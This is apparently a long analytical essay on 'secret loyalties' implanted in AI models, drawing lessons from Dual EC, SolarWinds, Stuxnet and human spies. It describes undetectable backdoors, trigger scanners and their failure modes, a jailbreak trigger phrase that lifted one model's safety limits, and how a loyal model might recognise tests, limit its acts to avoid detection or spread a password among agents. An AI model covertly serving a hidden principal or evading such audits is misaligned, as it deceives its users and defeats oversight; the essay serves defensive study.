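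Juniper believed that it had a safeguard, since a second generator was supposed to process Dual EC's output before anything left the device. But the second generator shared a counter with the routine that called Dual EC, and that routine left the counter at its stopping value, so the second generator never ran. The same release lengthened the nonces from 20 bytes to 32, enough for an eavesdropper to reconstruct the state. The laboratory that certified ScreenOS missed the error, as did several experienced researchers who later read the routine knowing that it probably contained a bug.

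In 2012 an intruder got into Juniper's source code and replaced Q. The only other part of the alteration was a matching change to the expected answer of a self-test. Anyone who held the old d could no longer use it, and the intruder presumably held the new one. Juniper shipped the altered software until December 2015, when it announced that an internal code review had found unauthorised code. Bloomberg attributed the change to APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, citing two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document.

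In *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*, Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2016) reconstructed these events from the software. They also bought one of the devices, installed a Q whose d they knew, and decrypted connections using only recorded traffic. The intruder would also have had to record traffic, so this backdoor needed an outside operator who could tap the right network. It could in principle expose every encrypted connection to a device with the altered software, but nobody has published how many connections the intruder read.

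The replaced constant stayed hidden for a little over three years, and the original weakness for seven. In *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (2018), Checkoway and colleagues point out that no test of the devices could have revealed the change, because the numbers looked equally random with either constant. They think the early changes by Juniper's own engineers mattered more than the intrusion, because they left the intruder with only a constant to replace. Adding a whole backdoor to clean software would have taken many more changes and carried more risk of discovery. Juniper's first repair put the old Q back, which shut out the intruder but restored access for anyone who knew the old d. The company agreed to remove Dual EC only after the press covered the research.

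The NSA's term for access that it alone can use is "nobody but us". Dual EC fitted this description better than the flaws in Crypto AG's machines, because any service that understood those flaws could exploit them, while exploiting Dual EC also required d. But this protection depended on nobody else being able to edit the constants, and somebody was able to edit them at Juniper.

### What there is to read in a model

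A model's architecture, the layout of the calculations that turn an input into an output, is also a design, and it is short enough for a person to read. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) surveys attacks that add a hidden branch to it. Such a branch can survive complete retraining. In one experiment the survey describes, researchers reset all the weights of an image classifier and retrained it on clean pictures. The hidden branch still worked 96.2 percent of the time, while an ordinary backdoor in the weights worked less than 2 percent of the time. Looking for a hidden branch is much like inspecting ScreenOS, and people aren't especially good at it. In another study, only 37 percent of professional reviewers noticed a branch that the researchers had inserted.

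A branch can check for a pattern and force an answer, but nobody knows how to write "advance this general's interests" as a few extra operations, so a loyalty of that kind would have to be in the weights. Reviewers of Dual EC had one constant of unknown origin to worry about, Q, since P was the curve's standard base point. They also had an equation, P = dQ, that specified exactly what a backdoor would look like. A model has billions of numbers whose origin nobody can trace, and nobody has a comparable equation for loyalty.

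Neural Cleanse provides something similar for one kind of backdoor. Suppose an attacker has trained a road-sign classifier to label any sign with a small yellow sticker as a speed limit, and the defender doesn't know about the sticker or which label it triggers. For each label, the program searches for the smallest patch that makes the classifier choose that label on almost any photograph. Most labels require a patch that covers much of the sign. The program flags the speed limit label because a patch the size of the sticker is enough.

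This depends on the model having a short list of possible answers and on one small change working for nearly every input. Attackers have already made the second condition less reliable by using triggers that vary from picture to picture. The model that drafts tenders for the ministry would meet neither condition. It can write any text, and no phrase added to an arbitrary request would make it favour the arms manufacturer. A search for the smallest trigger would find nothing unusual, just as it would with a model with no implanted loyalty.

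Trigger searches are better suited to a loyalty activated by a password, because there is a fixed string to find. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* accepts that they remain relevant in that case. But the search program still has to recognize the string when it finds it. With a road-sign classifier, it can check for a particular label. A model that becomes loyal when given the password may do something different each time, or nothing suspicious until an opportunity arises.

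### Backdoors that provably escape inspection

Some backdoors are undetectable by any practical test. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm delivers an accurate classifier, then secretly sells applicants instructions for changing a few digits of their applications so that the bank is sure to approve them. Goldwasser and colleagues proved two theorems about how well such a firm could hide the backdoor.

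Goldwasser and colleagues' first theorem shows that if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse), an attacker can backdoor a classifier from any training procedure so that no efficient tester who can only query it can distinguish it from the honest version. The attacker adds a checker for digital signatures. The checker treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature, and overrides the classifier's output only if the signature is valid. A tester would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor. But Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the checker, so someone who examines the weights might see it.

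The second theorem covers testers who have everything, including the weights and the training data. The attacker follows the prescribed training method, called random Fourier features, on the prescribed data, and tampers only with the random numbers that the method starts from. The tampered numbers contain a faint periodic pattern along a secret direction. Adding a small secret vector to an input reverses the effect of every feature and therefore the decision. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, as the theorem assumes, no algorithm that runs in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size) can distinguish the tampered numbers from properly generated ones.

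Dual EC had the same weakness, since its users could not tell whether the numbers built into it had been chosen to create a backdoor. The remedy is similar too. A client can rule out this particular attack by supplying the random numbers and verifying that the firm used them. But this only works if the client can prescribe the whole training method, which a company buying a finished language model cannot do.

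The second theorem covers only classifiers with a single hidden layer, which lack most of what makes language models useful. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether such a backdoor could survive the further training that real networks go through. More importantly for secret loyalties, both theorems concern backdoors with a key. A backdoor can be undetectable in this sense only if the inputs that activate it almost never occur in ordinary use, so somebody has to craft them. The ministry's drafting model acts on ordinary requests, so a tester who made the right one would see a biased answer, though they might not recognise it as biased. The theorems therefore give the strongest protection from detection to implants that need an outside operator, and they prove nothing either way about a model that acts on its own judgement.

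*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) later extended the mathematics to deeper networks. The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers into m. Any number of layers can follow, provided that they don't stretch or shrink distances too much. The backdoor is a secret vector z. Adding z to any input gives a very different input that the network treats as almost the same. Even a tester with unlimited computing power, trying to detect the backdoor, can beat guessing by only about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, which is small when m is much smaller than n.

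This holds because honest networks of this type also contain such pairs of inputs, and nobody can find them. The attacker's only advantage is knowing one of these pairs. Similarly, every choice of P and Q has a d, so proving that d exists does not prove that anybody knows it. Bogdanov and colleagues also report a defect that Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn had pointed out to them in the lattice-based backdoor of 2022. People without the key could efficiently find changes to the input that worked at least as well as the attacker's.

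Results about language models are weaker. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 construction that covers some language models, but it is far too slow to use, and even its models without a backdoor must contain scrambled circuits. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) applies the idea to modern image classifiers. Defences that examine the weights failed against the backdoor in experiments, but the paper's proof covers only an idealised setting.

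An attacker who poisons data has much less control than one who constructs the weights. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, summarises an argument by Kaneko that this limited control makes it impossible to implant cryptographic backdoors through training. The argument is that if a signature scheme is secure, no one can learn to recognise its valid signatures from examples, so poisoned examples cannot teach a model to do so. A defender with the weights could, in principle, reconstruct any check that a model can learn from examples. If Kaneko is right, the theorems mainly concern attackers inside a company who can edit the weights directly, and outsiders who poison public data are limited to less secure backdoors.

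### Do the results of 2026 break the assumptions?

The theorems' conclusions are guaranteed only if their assumptions are true. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published algorithms that refuted a famous assumption in the same field, the exponential time hypothesis. Under that hypothesis, the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, must grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

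The refutation does not contradict either 2022 theorem. Both assume that certain problems have no polynomial-time solution, and the new algorithms are faster than exponential but slower than polynomial. A proof that P equals NP would give 3-SAT a polynomial-time solution and make both assumptions false, but that question remains open. Attackers might have to use longer keys to get the same security. Even this is uncertain for lattice problems, because translating one into 3-SAT makes it much larger, which could cancel the gain in speed.

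The construction by Bogdanov and colleagues is even safer for the attacker in one respect, because its undetectability doesn't depend on any problem being computationally hard. They use an assumption about lattices only to show that nobody else can find inputs as good as the attacker's. If that assumption failed, others could find equally good inputs, but they still couldn't prove that anyone had tampered with the network.

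### Scanners for ordinary triggers

Most attackers will not use advanced cryptography, and against plain triggers the recent scanners have had some success. Khilar trained small models to answer questions about capital cities correctly unless the prompt began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", in which case they agreed with whatever wrong answer the user suggested. The scanner never runs the suspect model. It subtracts the weights of a trusted reference model from those of the suspect to get the difference, ΔW. For each word or word fragment k in the vocabulary, it takes the numbers xₖ that represent k inside the network and measures how strongly the difference acts on them:

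σ(k) = ‖ΔW xₖ‖

Ranking words by σ alone hardly works, because fine-tuning amplifies many of the same words whatever it teaches. The rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. The scanner therefore compares each word's score with its average μ(k) and spread s(k) among a few clean models:

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

For the model with the "Quartz ledger:" trigger, "ledger" ranked first out of 49,152 candidates. Khilar fixed the method before testing it on 14 ordinary backdoors in two model families, and each time the top candidate was part of the real trigger.

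Khilar's *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tried two methods of finding triggers in six open-weight models without using their weights. One method feeds a model's answers back to it as new prompts, in the hope that it will eventually produce its own trigger. The other repeats the same prompt. Khilar also reports the results of a scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues, which runs the suspect model under 510 different settings.

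| Scanner | Access | Tested on | Found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khilar | Weights, plus clean models for comparison | Models with about 360 million parameters | 14 of 14 triggers | 0 of 6 clean models |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Runs the model | 41 models with hidden triggers | 36 of 41 models | None |
| Feeding answers back | Questions and answers only | Six open-weight models | A trigger in 2.16% of runs | 0.17% of runs |
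| Repeating one prompt | Questions and answers only | The same six models | A trigger in 0.83% of runs | 0% of runs |

The percentages in the last two rows are less discouraging than they look, because a tester can easily repeat the runs. If every run were independent and had the average chance of success, a hundred runs of the feedback method would expose a backdoored model almost nine times in ten and raise at least one false alarm on about one clean model in six. But the success rate varied widely between models. The feedback method found triggers in 7 percent of runs on the Chinese model Qwen-3, while neither method found any on one of the other models.

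Khilar's false-alarm figure is less reliable than it looks. An earlier version of the scanner flagged two of the six clean models, and Khilar then corrected it for differences in how strongly training had changed the weights. With only six clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be over a third. An attacker who knows what the scanner measures can also train a model to evade it without weakening the backdoor.

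Model size is another problem. Khilar tested no models above half a billion parameters. According to the same paper, Lelle found that another way of examining weights separated clean and backdoored models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters, but scored 0.65 at 7 billion, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The final report of TrojAI, an American government research programme on hidden triggers, also concluded that examining weights works best on small models and degrades badly on large ones.

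Khilar's scanner can give a correct answer without providing the kind of understanding that Shumow and Ferguson had. When Khilar restored all the weights that the scanner had examined to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97 percent of the time. The scanner had detected a trace left by the training, while the mechanism was elsewhere or existed in several copies. The method also needs an untampered earlier version of the model for comparison, much as investigators of ScreenOS compared old and new releases. If somebody implanted a loyalty during the original training, there may be no such version.

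All these scanners search for a trigger. Auditing a model by questioning it about its aims, or probing its internal activity for hidden goals, would be more relevant to a loyalty without a trigger.

### Could a rival capture a loyalty?

The intruder at Juniper took over a backdoor by changing who held the key. Whether a rival could take over a model's implanted loyalty in the same way depends on how the model identifies the party it serves.

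Anyone who learns a password for unlimited obedience can use it, and a plain string will appear in the logs of any conversation where the principal types it. How easily others can take over a backdoor depends on its design, as the two backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues show. With the lattice-based backdoor, an observer who sees one altered application beside the original can subtract one from the other, recover the secret vector and alter any other application. With the signature-based backdoor, an observer cannot make a new signed example, however many they collect. But if Kaneko's argument holds, an attacker who relies on poisoned data cannot teach a model to check signatures, and is left with passwords that others can copy.

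A rival who could retrain the model might also replace the password, which is closer to what happened at Juniper. This might be easier than implanting a backdoor from scratch, since the model would already have learned to obey and would need only a new signal, but it would take an experiment to find out. The change would also be harder to interpret than the one in ScreenOS, where anyone who compared two versions could see that a constant was different. Ordinary fine-tuning alters weights throughout a model, so a comparison would show that something had changed but not that the model now obeyed someone else.

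If a model is loyal to a named person, a rival has no string to steal. As with the general in the Crypto AG comparison, the rival would have to impersonate the principal. Even that may not work if the model takes no orders and acts only on what it knows of the principal's interests. A rival could perhaps mislead it with forged news about what the principal wants, but this would influence individual decisions without changing the loyalty. To redirect the loyalty, the rival would have to train the model to care about somebody else. Replacing one name in the training examples is easy, but the model's knowledge of the first person and its habit of helping them might survive the new training, which could leave it loyal to both people.

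The same difference matters to defenders, who can block a password once they know it. In six of Khilar's models, deleting from each prompt the word that the scanner had found cut the backdoor's success rate from 100 percent to an average of 5 percent, with no loss of accuracy on normal questions. Deleting a person's name would do much less against a model loyal to that person. The ministry's drafting model, for example, could favour its manufacturer in a tender that never mentioned the company.

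## SolarWinds and Stuxnet: how far implanted code spread and who chose its targets

Some implants in products need an outside operator to do harm and others do not, so this need does not neatly separate products from a model that acts on its own. Crypto AG's machines and Juniper's firewalls did no harm until somebody intercepted the traffic and decrypted it. The code that intruders hid in SolarWinds' network software in 2020 also depended on people, who had to send it commands. But Stuxnet, a computer worm aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, carried out its sabotage without commands from anyone.

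### From an altered build to a list of victims

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their computer networks. According to SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, intruders had been inside the company's systems for at least nine months by October 2019, when they tested whether they could get their code into a release. They planted a tool that inserted the backdoor during the build, the automated process that turns source code into the program customers install. They left the programmers' source code unchanged, so a programmer who reviewed it would have found nothing wrong. SolarWinds digitally signed the finished program, which assured customers that it was genuine, and released it in routine updates between March and June 2020.

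The security company FireEye, itself a victim, named the backdoor SUNBURST. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) describes how the backdoor stayed idle for 12 to 14 days after a customer installed the update. It then checked the machine against a built-in list of antivirus and analysis tools, and if certain ones were running, it waited and tried again later. Next it queried the internet's address directory for a web address that partly encoded the name of the victim's network. The attackers controlled the answers and could see which organisation the query came from. Some answers made the code shut down permanently. Another kind directed it to a command server, through which the operators could copy files, run programs or restart the machine.

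The operators could therefore pick their victims from what FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, called "a menu of 17,000 different companies" in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021). Once inside a chosen organisation, they first stole the keys and tokens that identify its users, so that they could log in as staff, and then went after emails and documents. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the senators that substantial evidence pointed to Russia's foreign intelligence service and none pointed anywhere else.

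Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an altered version of Orion. SolarWinds estimates that the attackers hacked fewer than 100 of them through it. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, reported a White House count from February 2021 of nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The two figures may differ because investigators also found victims who did not use SolarWinds' products. On either count, the attackers exploited well under 1 percent of the organisations that had received the update. They could not have reached all the others, because some customers never installed the download and others ran it on servers without internet access, where the code could not contact the attackers.

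### The bottleneck of human attention

Each intrusion took skilled work. The operators often set up separate servers for a victim, gave them names copied from the victim's network and mostly used internet addresses in the victim's country. Smith told the senators that Microsoft had reviewed the engineering steps it had seen and concluded that at least 1,000 engineers had worked on the whole effort.

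Microsoft's *Deep dive into the Solorigate second-stage activation* (2021) estimates that hands-on work in victims' networks began as early as May 2020. In June the attackers stopped adding the backdoor to new builds. Microsoft suggests they may have had enough interesting targets by then and wanted to focus on exploiting them. If so, the attackers' time limited the operation more than the number of available victims did.

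Caution could also explain the small number. Mandia thought this group cared more about staying hidden than about completing its mission, and every further intrusion risked detection. The public evidence doesn't show how much of the restraint came from caution and how much from a shortage of labour. The difference matters because a model that needs no operator removes the shortage of labour but can still get caught.

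### Stuxnet ran on its own

Enrichment plants spin uranium gas in centrifuges at high speed. Small industrial computers, called controllers, run the machinery, and engineers program them from ordinary Windows computers that usually have no internet connection. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* describes how the worm could reach these computers on USB sticks and in infected project files. Its makers could not expect to send it commands on an isolated network, so they built everything it needed for the sabotage into the worm.

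Symantec's analysts worked out the attack from the code:

1. The worm looked for a particular model of Siemens controller with a particular communications module.
2. It counted the attached frequency converters, devices that set the speed of a motor. It needed at least 33 from either or both of two manufacturers, one in Tehran and one in Finland.
3. It monitored the converters until it had recorded enough readings between 807 and 1,210 hertz. A counter started at 1,187,136, rose by at most 60 a minute and had to reach 2,299,104. The wait was therefore at least (2,299,104 − 1,187,136) / 60 ≈ 18,533 minutes, or about 13 days.
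4. Two hours later it drove the motors up to 1,410 hertz for about 15 minutes, then let normal operation resume.
5. After roughly another 27 days it slowed them to 2 hertz for about 50 minutes and then set them to 1,064 hertz. The two kinds of attack then alternated.

During each attack, the worm sent the plant's monitoring system normal readings that it had recorded earlier. It also suspended a routine that might have shut the machinery down safely, and it showed a clean copy of the program to any engineer who inspected the controller. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* reported that centrifuges at Natanz had broken at a high rate even for machines with their poor record, and that Stuxnet could have been the cause.

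People still helped spread the worm. Its makers released at least three variants in 2009 and 2010 and introduced them into five organisations with a presence in Iran, some more than once. Copies that could reach the internet contacted a server and could download updates. But when a copy reached the right controllers, nobody had to approve the target or order the attack. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, describes an earlier version as "designed to be autonomous". Stuxnet therefore shows that a backdoored product does not always need an outside operator.

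### Fixed conditions and judgment

Unlike a loyal model, Stuxnet had no judgment. The earlier version, 0.5, which attacked valves instead of motors, came closest to choosing its targets. It used the labels that the plant's engineers had given their equipment to work out how the centrifuges were arranged. It then scored each group of centrifuges and attacked the six highest-scoring groups out of a possible 18. But its makers had fixed the scoring in advance, and the labels had to fit a template, with module names from "A21" to "A28" like those at Natanz. If the engineers had used a different naming scheme, the code would probably have found nothing to attack.

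The worm's spread shows the same lack of judgment. By 29 September 2010 Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60 percent of them in Iran and the rest in more than 150 other countries. Nearly all of these infections were useless to the attackers, and each gave someone else a chance to find the worm. The security writer Bruce Schneier asked why it did not erase itself when it detected that it was on the wrong network. A human saboteur would have seen the problem without being told, and a sufficiently capable model might too.

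Because every condition was in the code, Symantec's analysis also let other operators check whether they were in danger. A waterworks with a dozen frequency converters could conclude that this sabotage routine would never run there. If a developer discovered that its model was loyal to a foreign government, its customers would have no such conditions to check. The narrow secret loyalties that Lamerton and Roger trained are an intermediate case. The attacker fixes the condition in advance, as with Stuxnet, but nobody can yet read it from the model's weights.

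Symantec guessed that Stuxnet had taken five to ten core developers about six months, with a replica of the target's equipment for testing. That work was for one kind of plant, whereas the SolarWinds operators had to work on each victim separately after delivery. Neither method adapts easily to thousands of different targets. A capable model already has a good deal of information about tenders, software and ministries, so one with an implanted loyalty might need neither a team of operators nor a separate design for each target.

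### How investigators found the two implants

Neither discovery began with a routine inspection of the product. *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc* (Mandia, 2021) traces FireEye's discovery to an alert in late November 2020. An employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes, and security staff found that the employee had not registered it. More than 100 people worked on the investigation, and they took apart the company's copy of Orion after exhausting nearly every other lead. Mandia told the senators that the update contained 18,000 files and that his staff worked through more than a million lines of low-level code. FireEye informed SolarWinds on 12 December and published its findings the next day.

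Stuxnet was discovered because it malfunctioned. Sergey Ulasen, who worked for VirusBlokAda, a small antivirus company in Belarus, described the discovery in an interview with Kaspersky (2011), *The Man Who Found Stuxnet*. A customer in Iran had computers that kept crashing and restarting. Ulasen first suspected a conflict between programs, but dropped that idea when he learned that machines with a fresh installation of Windows also crashed. VirusBlokAda reported the worm on 17 June 2010. International inspectors at Natanz had noticed centrifuges failing at an unprecedented rate that January, according to *Countdown to Zero Day*, a book about the case, but the cause remained unknown.

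| Implant | Earliest known date | Found by | Concealment time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds backdoor | An altered file signed on 24 March 2020 | FireEye, December 2020 | Almost nine months |
| Stuxnet, the version that changed motor speeds | June 2009 | VirusBlokAda, June 2010 | About a year |
| Stuxnet 0.5 | November 2007 | Symantec | About five years |

The last row is the most surprising, because somebody submitted Stuxnet 0.5 to a public malware-scanning service in November 2007. Experts could examine the file, but Symantec recognised what it was only after studying its successors. If we count to the discovery of the Stuxnet family, Stuxnet 0.5 stayed concealed for two years and seven months.

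The second phone was a trace left by the operators, not by the code in Orion. People who log in, move between machines and copy files leave many such traces. A loyal model that acted alone would leave none of them, so it couldn't be exposed the way SolarWinds was. It would also have no reason to crash anybody's computer. Investigators would have to notice something odd in the model's work. FireEye confirmed its suspicion by taking Orion apart line by line, but investigators couldn't do that with a model.

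### When every copy can choose its own targets

More than a billion people now use AI. In a survey that Banerjee and Aarne cite, 64 percent of American federal employees used it daily or several times a week. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes how the same few models have spread through the government. In August 2025 the agency that handles federal purchasing signed agreements for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and whole departments have since given such models to all their staff. Congressional offices mostly use the same commercial products as the public. The Pentagon signed agreements with four AI companies in 2025, each worth up to $200 million.

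AI's share of programming has grown even faster. Banerjee and Aarne report that AI was generating 25 to 30 percent of new code at major technology companies, but that figure is out of date. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, reported that AI had written all of his code in December 2025. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.

A popular model therefore reaches far more organisations than Orion did. But the SolarWinds operators already had more victims than they could use, so a longer list would not have helped them much. With a loyal model, the victim would pay for the skilled labour that the attackers of 2020 had to provide themselves. If the official at the ministry asks a model loyal to the arms manufacturer for a draft tender, the ministry pays for the system that reads the background, detects that nobody will check the result and writes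 the requirements.

This would make small targets worth attacking. An intelligence officer with time for 100 victims will choose a treasury over a town council. But a loyal model already drafting the council's contracts could favour its principal there with almost no extra work. Many small favours might add up to something valuable, though a town council would probably matter little to somebody planning a coup.

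Isolation would also give less protection against a model with an implanted loyalty. A server without internet access was safe from SUNBURST, but such a model on an isolated military network could still give biased advice or write a flaw into a program. Stuxnet could also do damage on an isolated network, but it needed a description of the network in advance, which the model would not. Isolation would still hinder spying, because the model would need some way to send stolen information to its principal.

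If a model's backdoor needs a password, attackers still mostly have to work on each target separately, as the SolarWinds operators did. Banerjee and Aarne suggest, for example, that spies could write the password into code they have already broken into, where a coding model would read it. In a separate essay, Banerjee imagines a way around this. If millions of AI agents shared one backdoored model and exchanged messages, a single triggered agent could pass the password to others, which could pass it on, much as copies of Stuxnet passed updates to one another. Banerjee offers this only as a quick idea.

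The SolarWinds attackers could see their whole list of victims and stop at about 100. Without an operator, copies of a model would find it harder to limit their total number of acts, because each copy normally sees only its own task. Suppose 100,000 copies each notice a good opportunity, but the principal would be best served by 100 acts in total, because each act risks detection. Each copy could act at random with a probability of 1 in 1,000, but it would first have to estimate how many copies were in the same position. If that estimate were ten times too low, the copies would commit about 1,000 acts, and a pattern might become visible. The principal could set a limit for them, but would have to fix it in advance or stay in contact.

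Banerjee raises a related problem with the hypothetical coding model that plants flaws in American software. A backdoor that activates in all American code would activate so often that someone would quite plausibly find it before release. One that activates only on an obscure string such as "var_47" is much easier to hide, but affects only code containing that string. A model with good judgment could in principle escape this trade-off by being present everywhere and acting only in the few cases that mattered most.

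### What defenders gain from identical copies

All copies of a released model have the same weights, so whatever a tester learns from one copy applies to the rest. Testing can also go much further than it could with a sealed cipher machine. An auditor could have the model draft the same tender a thousand times, then another thousand times without the remark that nobody will check it, and compare the results. If the model misbehaves in one out of every 10,000 requests of a certain kind, the chance of seeing it at least once in 30,000 independent tests is

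1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^30,000 ≈ 95 percent.

Testing a model only works if the tests include the right kind of request, the auditor can recognise a bad answer, and the model can't tell a test from real work. SUNBURST avoided analysis by checking for a fixed list of tools, and FireEye could decode some of the entries. A model might notice many subtler signs of a test, and researchers have trained models to behave well unless a chosen condition is present.

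The provider's records are another advantage when customers use a model over the internet, because every request and answer passes through the provider's computers. If the provider keeps these records and later learns of a loyalty, it can search them for suspicious tenders and warn the people affected. In the SolarWinds case, by contrast, Smith told the senators that Microsoft could see the attack on its customers only when it reached their cloud services, because it had begun on servers in the customers' own buildings. Several companies and agencies each held part of the evidence, and Smith thought only the attacker knew everything that had happened.

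These records don't exist for a model that a customer runs on its own machines, and the most secretive customers are the most likely to insist on running it themselves. Where the records do exist, they would contain the biased tender, but a reader who knew nothing about the arms trade might see only a demanding list of requirements.

### Can rival models check one another?

After the attack, SolarWinds began building its software in three separate environments with different login details and comparing the results. An intruder would now have to carry out the same attack in all three and produce matching results. Dave Banerjee has proposed something similar for AI models. A principal who plants a loyalty in one company's model has probably not done so at the others, so a government that suspects one model could give the same task to models from several companies and have them check each other's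 work. Banerjee contrasts planted loyalties with accidental misalignment, which could affect every company's models for the same reason.

Comparing the outputs of models is harder than comparing builds. Honest builds from the same source code should match, so any unexplained difference is suspicious. Three honest models asked to write a tender will produce three different documents, and somebody has to judge whether a difference benefits anyone. Code written by models is easier to check, because a rival model can look for a flaw and demonstrate it by exploiting it. With a tender, a rival model could at least point out that only one manufacturer meets the requirements, and an official could check that claim without understanding either model.

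One of the two exceptions Banerjee allows is an actor who can compromise every leading AI company. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of three companies has a 5 percent chance of releasing a model loyal to a given principal. If these chances are independent, the chance that all three models are loyal is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000. If there is also a 1 percent chance that the principal can compromise all three companies by one route, the chance rises to at least 1 in 100. Adding more companies to the comparison hardly helps if the same route can compromise them too.

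The SolarWinds attackers altered one update, which went to organisations that had little in common except a supplier. AI companies also share sources of training data, above all the public internet. Text by Pliny the Liberator, the researcher behind the DeepSeek R1 backdoor, also got into the training data of xAI's Grok 4. Banerjee reports that typing "!Pliny" was enough to remove Grok 4's safety restrictions, an effect Pliny apparently did not intend. One person's writing thus affected models from two rival companies. Both backdoors were crude, however, and nobody has shown that public text can implant a sophisticated loyalty in even one model.

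A government might not need to hide anything in training data. The Foundation for American Innovation says that the American executive branch buys AI companies' products, decides on export licences for the chips they depend on and enforces competition law against them. A president who wanted favourable treatment could pressure all of these companies at once, or they might anticipate the president's wishes without being asked. Models from different American companies could then agree because they shared a bias. The executive branch also contains every institution now able to evaluate these models for the government. The Foundation therefore wants Congress to set up its own evaluator, perhaps within the Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress. A foreign model might also help as a check, since the president could not pressure its developer in the same way, but it could have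 a loyalty of its own.

The other exception is a company so far ahead that no rival's model can follow what its model is doing. Banerjee thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull ahead like this, and so doesn't regard cross-checking as a complete solution. A weaker model would still be of some use, because checking work is often easier than producing it. It could run tests on a program or look up who could meet a tender's requirements, though it would probably miss a flaw that depended on ideas it did not understand. It would also need access to the work. A company far in the lead might keep its best models in-house to design and train their successors, and rivals' models could not check that work unless the company chose to share it.

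## Human spies: hidden loyalty with judgment

Stuxnet could not exercise judgment, but a human spy decides which documents to copy, what to report and when to lie low. A model with a broad loyalty would make similar decisions, so Forethought's comparison of such models to spies is a good one. Two American spies whom the FBI arrested in 2001 are useful test cases. One used this freedom mainly to choose when to act, while the other could also influence what her government believed.

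### Robert Hanssen, who stopped and started

Robert Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and spent most of his career working against Soviet intelligence. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), he sold secrets to Moscow in three periods. He first offered his services to Soviet military intelligence (the GRU) in November 1979, and stopped in the spring of 1981 after his wife found him reading one of its messages in the basement. In October 1985 he volunteered to the KGB. He stopped again in December 1991 and said he did so out of guilt. The inspectors were sceptical, because the Soviet Union was collapsing and Hanssen knew that the FBI and CIA had begun a new hunt for a mole. He resumed spying in 1999, when he was short of money, and continued until his arrest in February 2001.

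The FBI took twenty-one years to identify Robert Hanssen, but he was actively spying for only about nine of them. Its only background reinvestigation of him took place in 1996, during a period when he wasn't spying. It still turned up several warning signs, but nobody followed them up.

Hanssen had access to far more than his work required. Soon after arriving in New York, he spent hours in an unguarded file room, reading Soviet espionage files and identifying the FBI's sources. Later he joined the unit that analysed Soviet intelligence, and from 1995 he had a computer linked to the FBI's case system. He gave the KGB thousands of pages, and his second period of spying contributed to the execution of at least three people who were secretly helping the United States.

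Robert Hanssen never told the Russians his name, and he usually left packages at dead drops, which are agreed hiding places, instead of meeting anyone. He was careless in other ways. He put KGB cash into a savings account in his own name, a block from FBI headquarters. In 1990 his brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, reported that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash in a drawer, but a supervisor dismissed the matter. When technicians found password-breaking software on Hanssen's computer, he claimed he needed it to connect a colour printer.

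Meanwhile the FBI was sure that the mole worked for the CIA. It pursued an innocent CIA officer for years and sent the Justice Department a 70-page report describing him as a significant KGB mole. None of the FBI's own checks had pointed to Hanssen, but in late 2000 it received information that identified him. The public version of the review does not name the source.

Hanssen also searched the case system for his own name, his address and his dead drops to check whether he was under investigation. The system logged these searches, but nobody reviewed the log. The inspectors recommended auditing for such searches, and the idea carries over well to AI agents with access to a company's files. A developer could check whether a model looks up audit plans that its task doesn't require, or plant a false file about an investigation and see whether the model opens it. Both checks would miss a model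 that judged its risk from the conversation alone.

### Ana Montes, who wrote the assessments

Ana Montes became an analyst at the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) in September 1985. The FBI believes she was already a fully recruited Cuban spy on her first day, CNN (2016) reported. She specialised in Cuba from 1992 and was the agency's senior analyst on the country when the FBI arrested her. She spied because she thought the United States had no right to impose its will on other countries.

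Michigan Public (2023) describes how Montes memorised secrets at work and typed them up on a laptop at home, without taking any documents. The FBI agent Stephen McCoy, in *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint, Arrest Warrant, and Search Warrants* (2001), explains how she kept in touch with Havana. A Cuban station read out groups of digits on shortwave radio. Montes typed them into the laptop, and a program on a disk turned them into Spanish text. She replied with encrypted disks or by calling a pager from a pay phone and entering a code.

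Her handler told her to run a wiping program after every message. In May 2001 agents secretly copied the laptop's drive and recovered about eleven pages of text she had deleted. In one passage the handler thanked her for information about an American intelligence officer who was coming to Cuba undercover, and wrote that the Cubans had been "waiting here for him with open arms".

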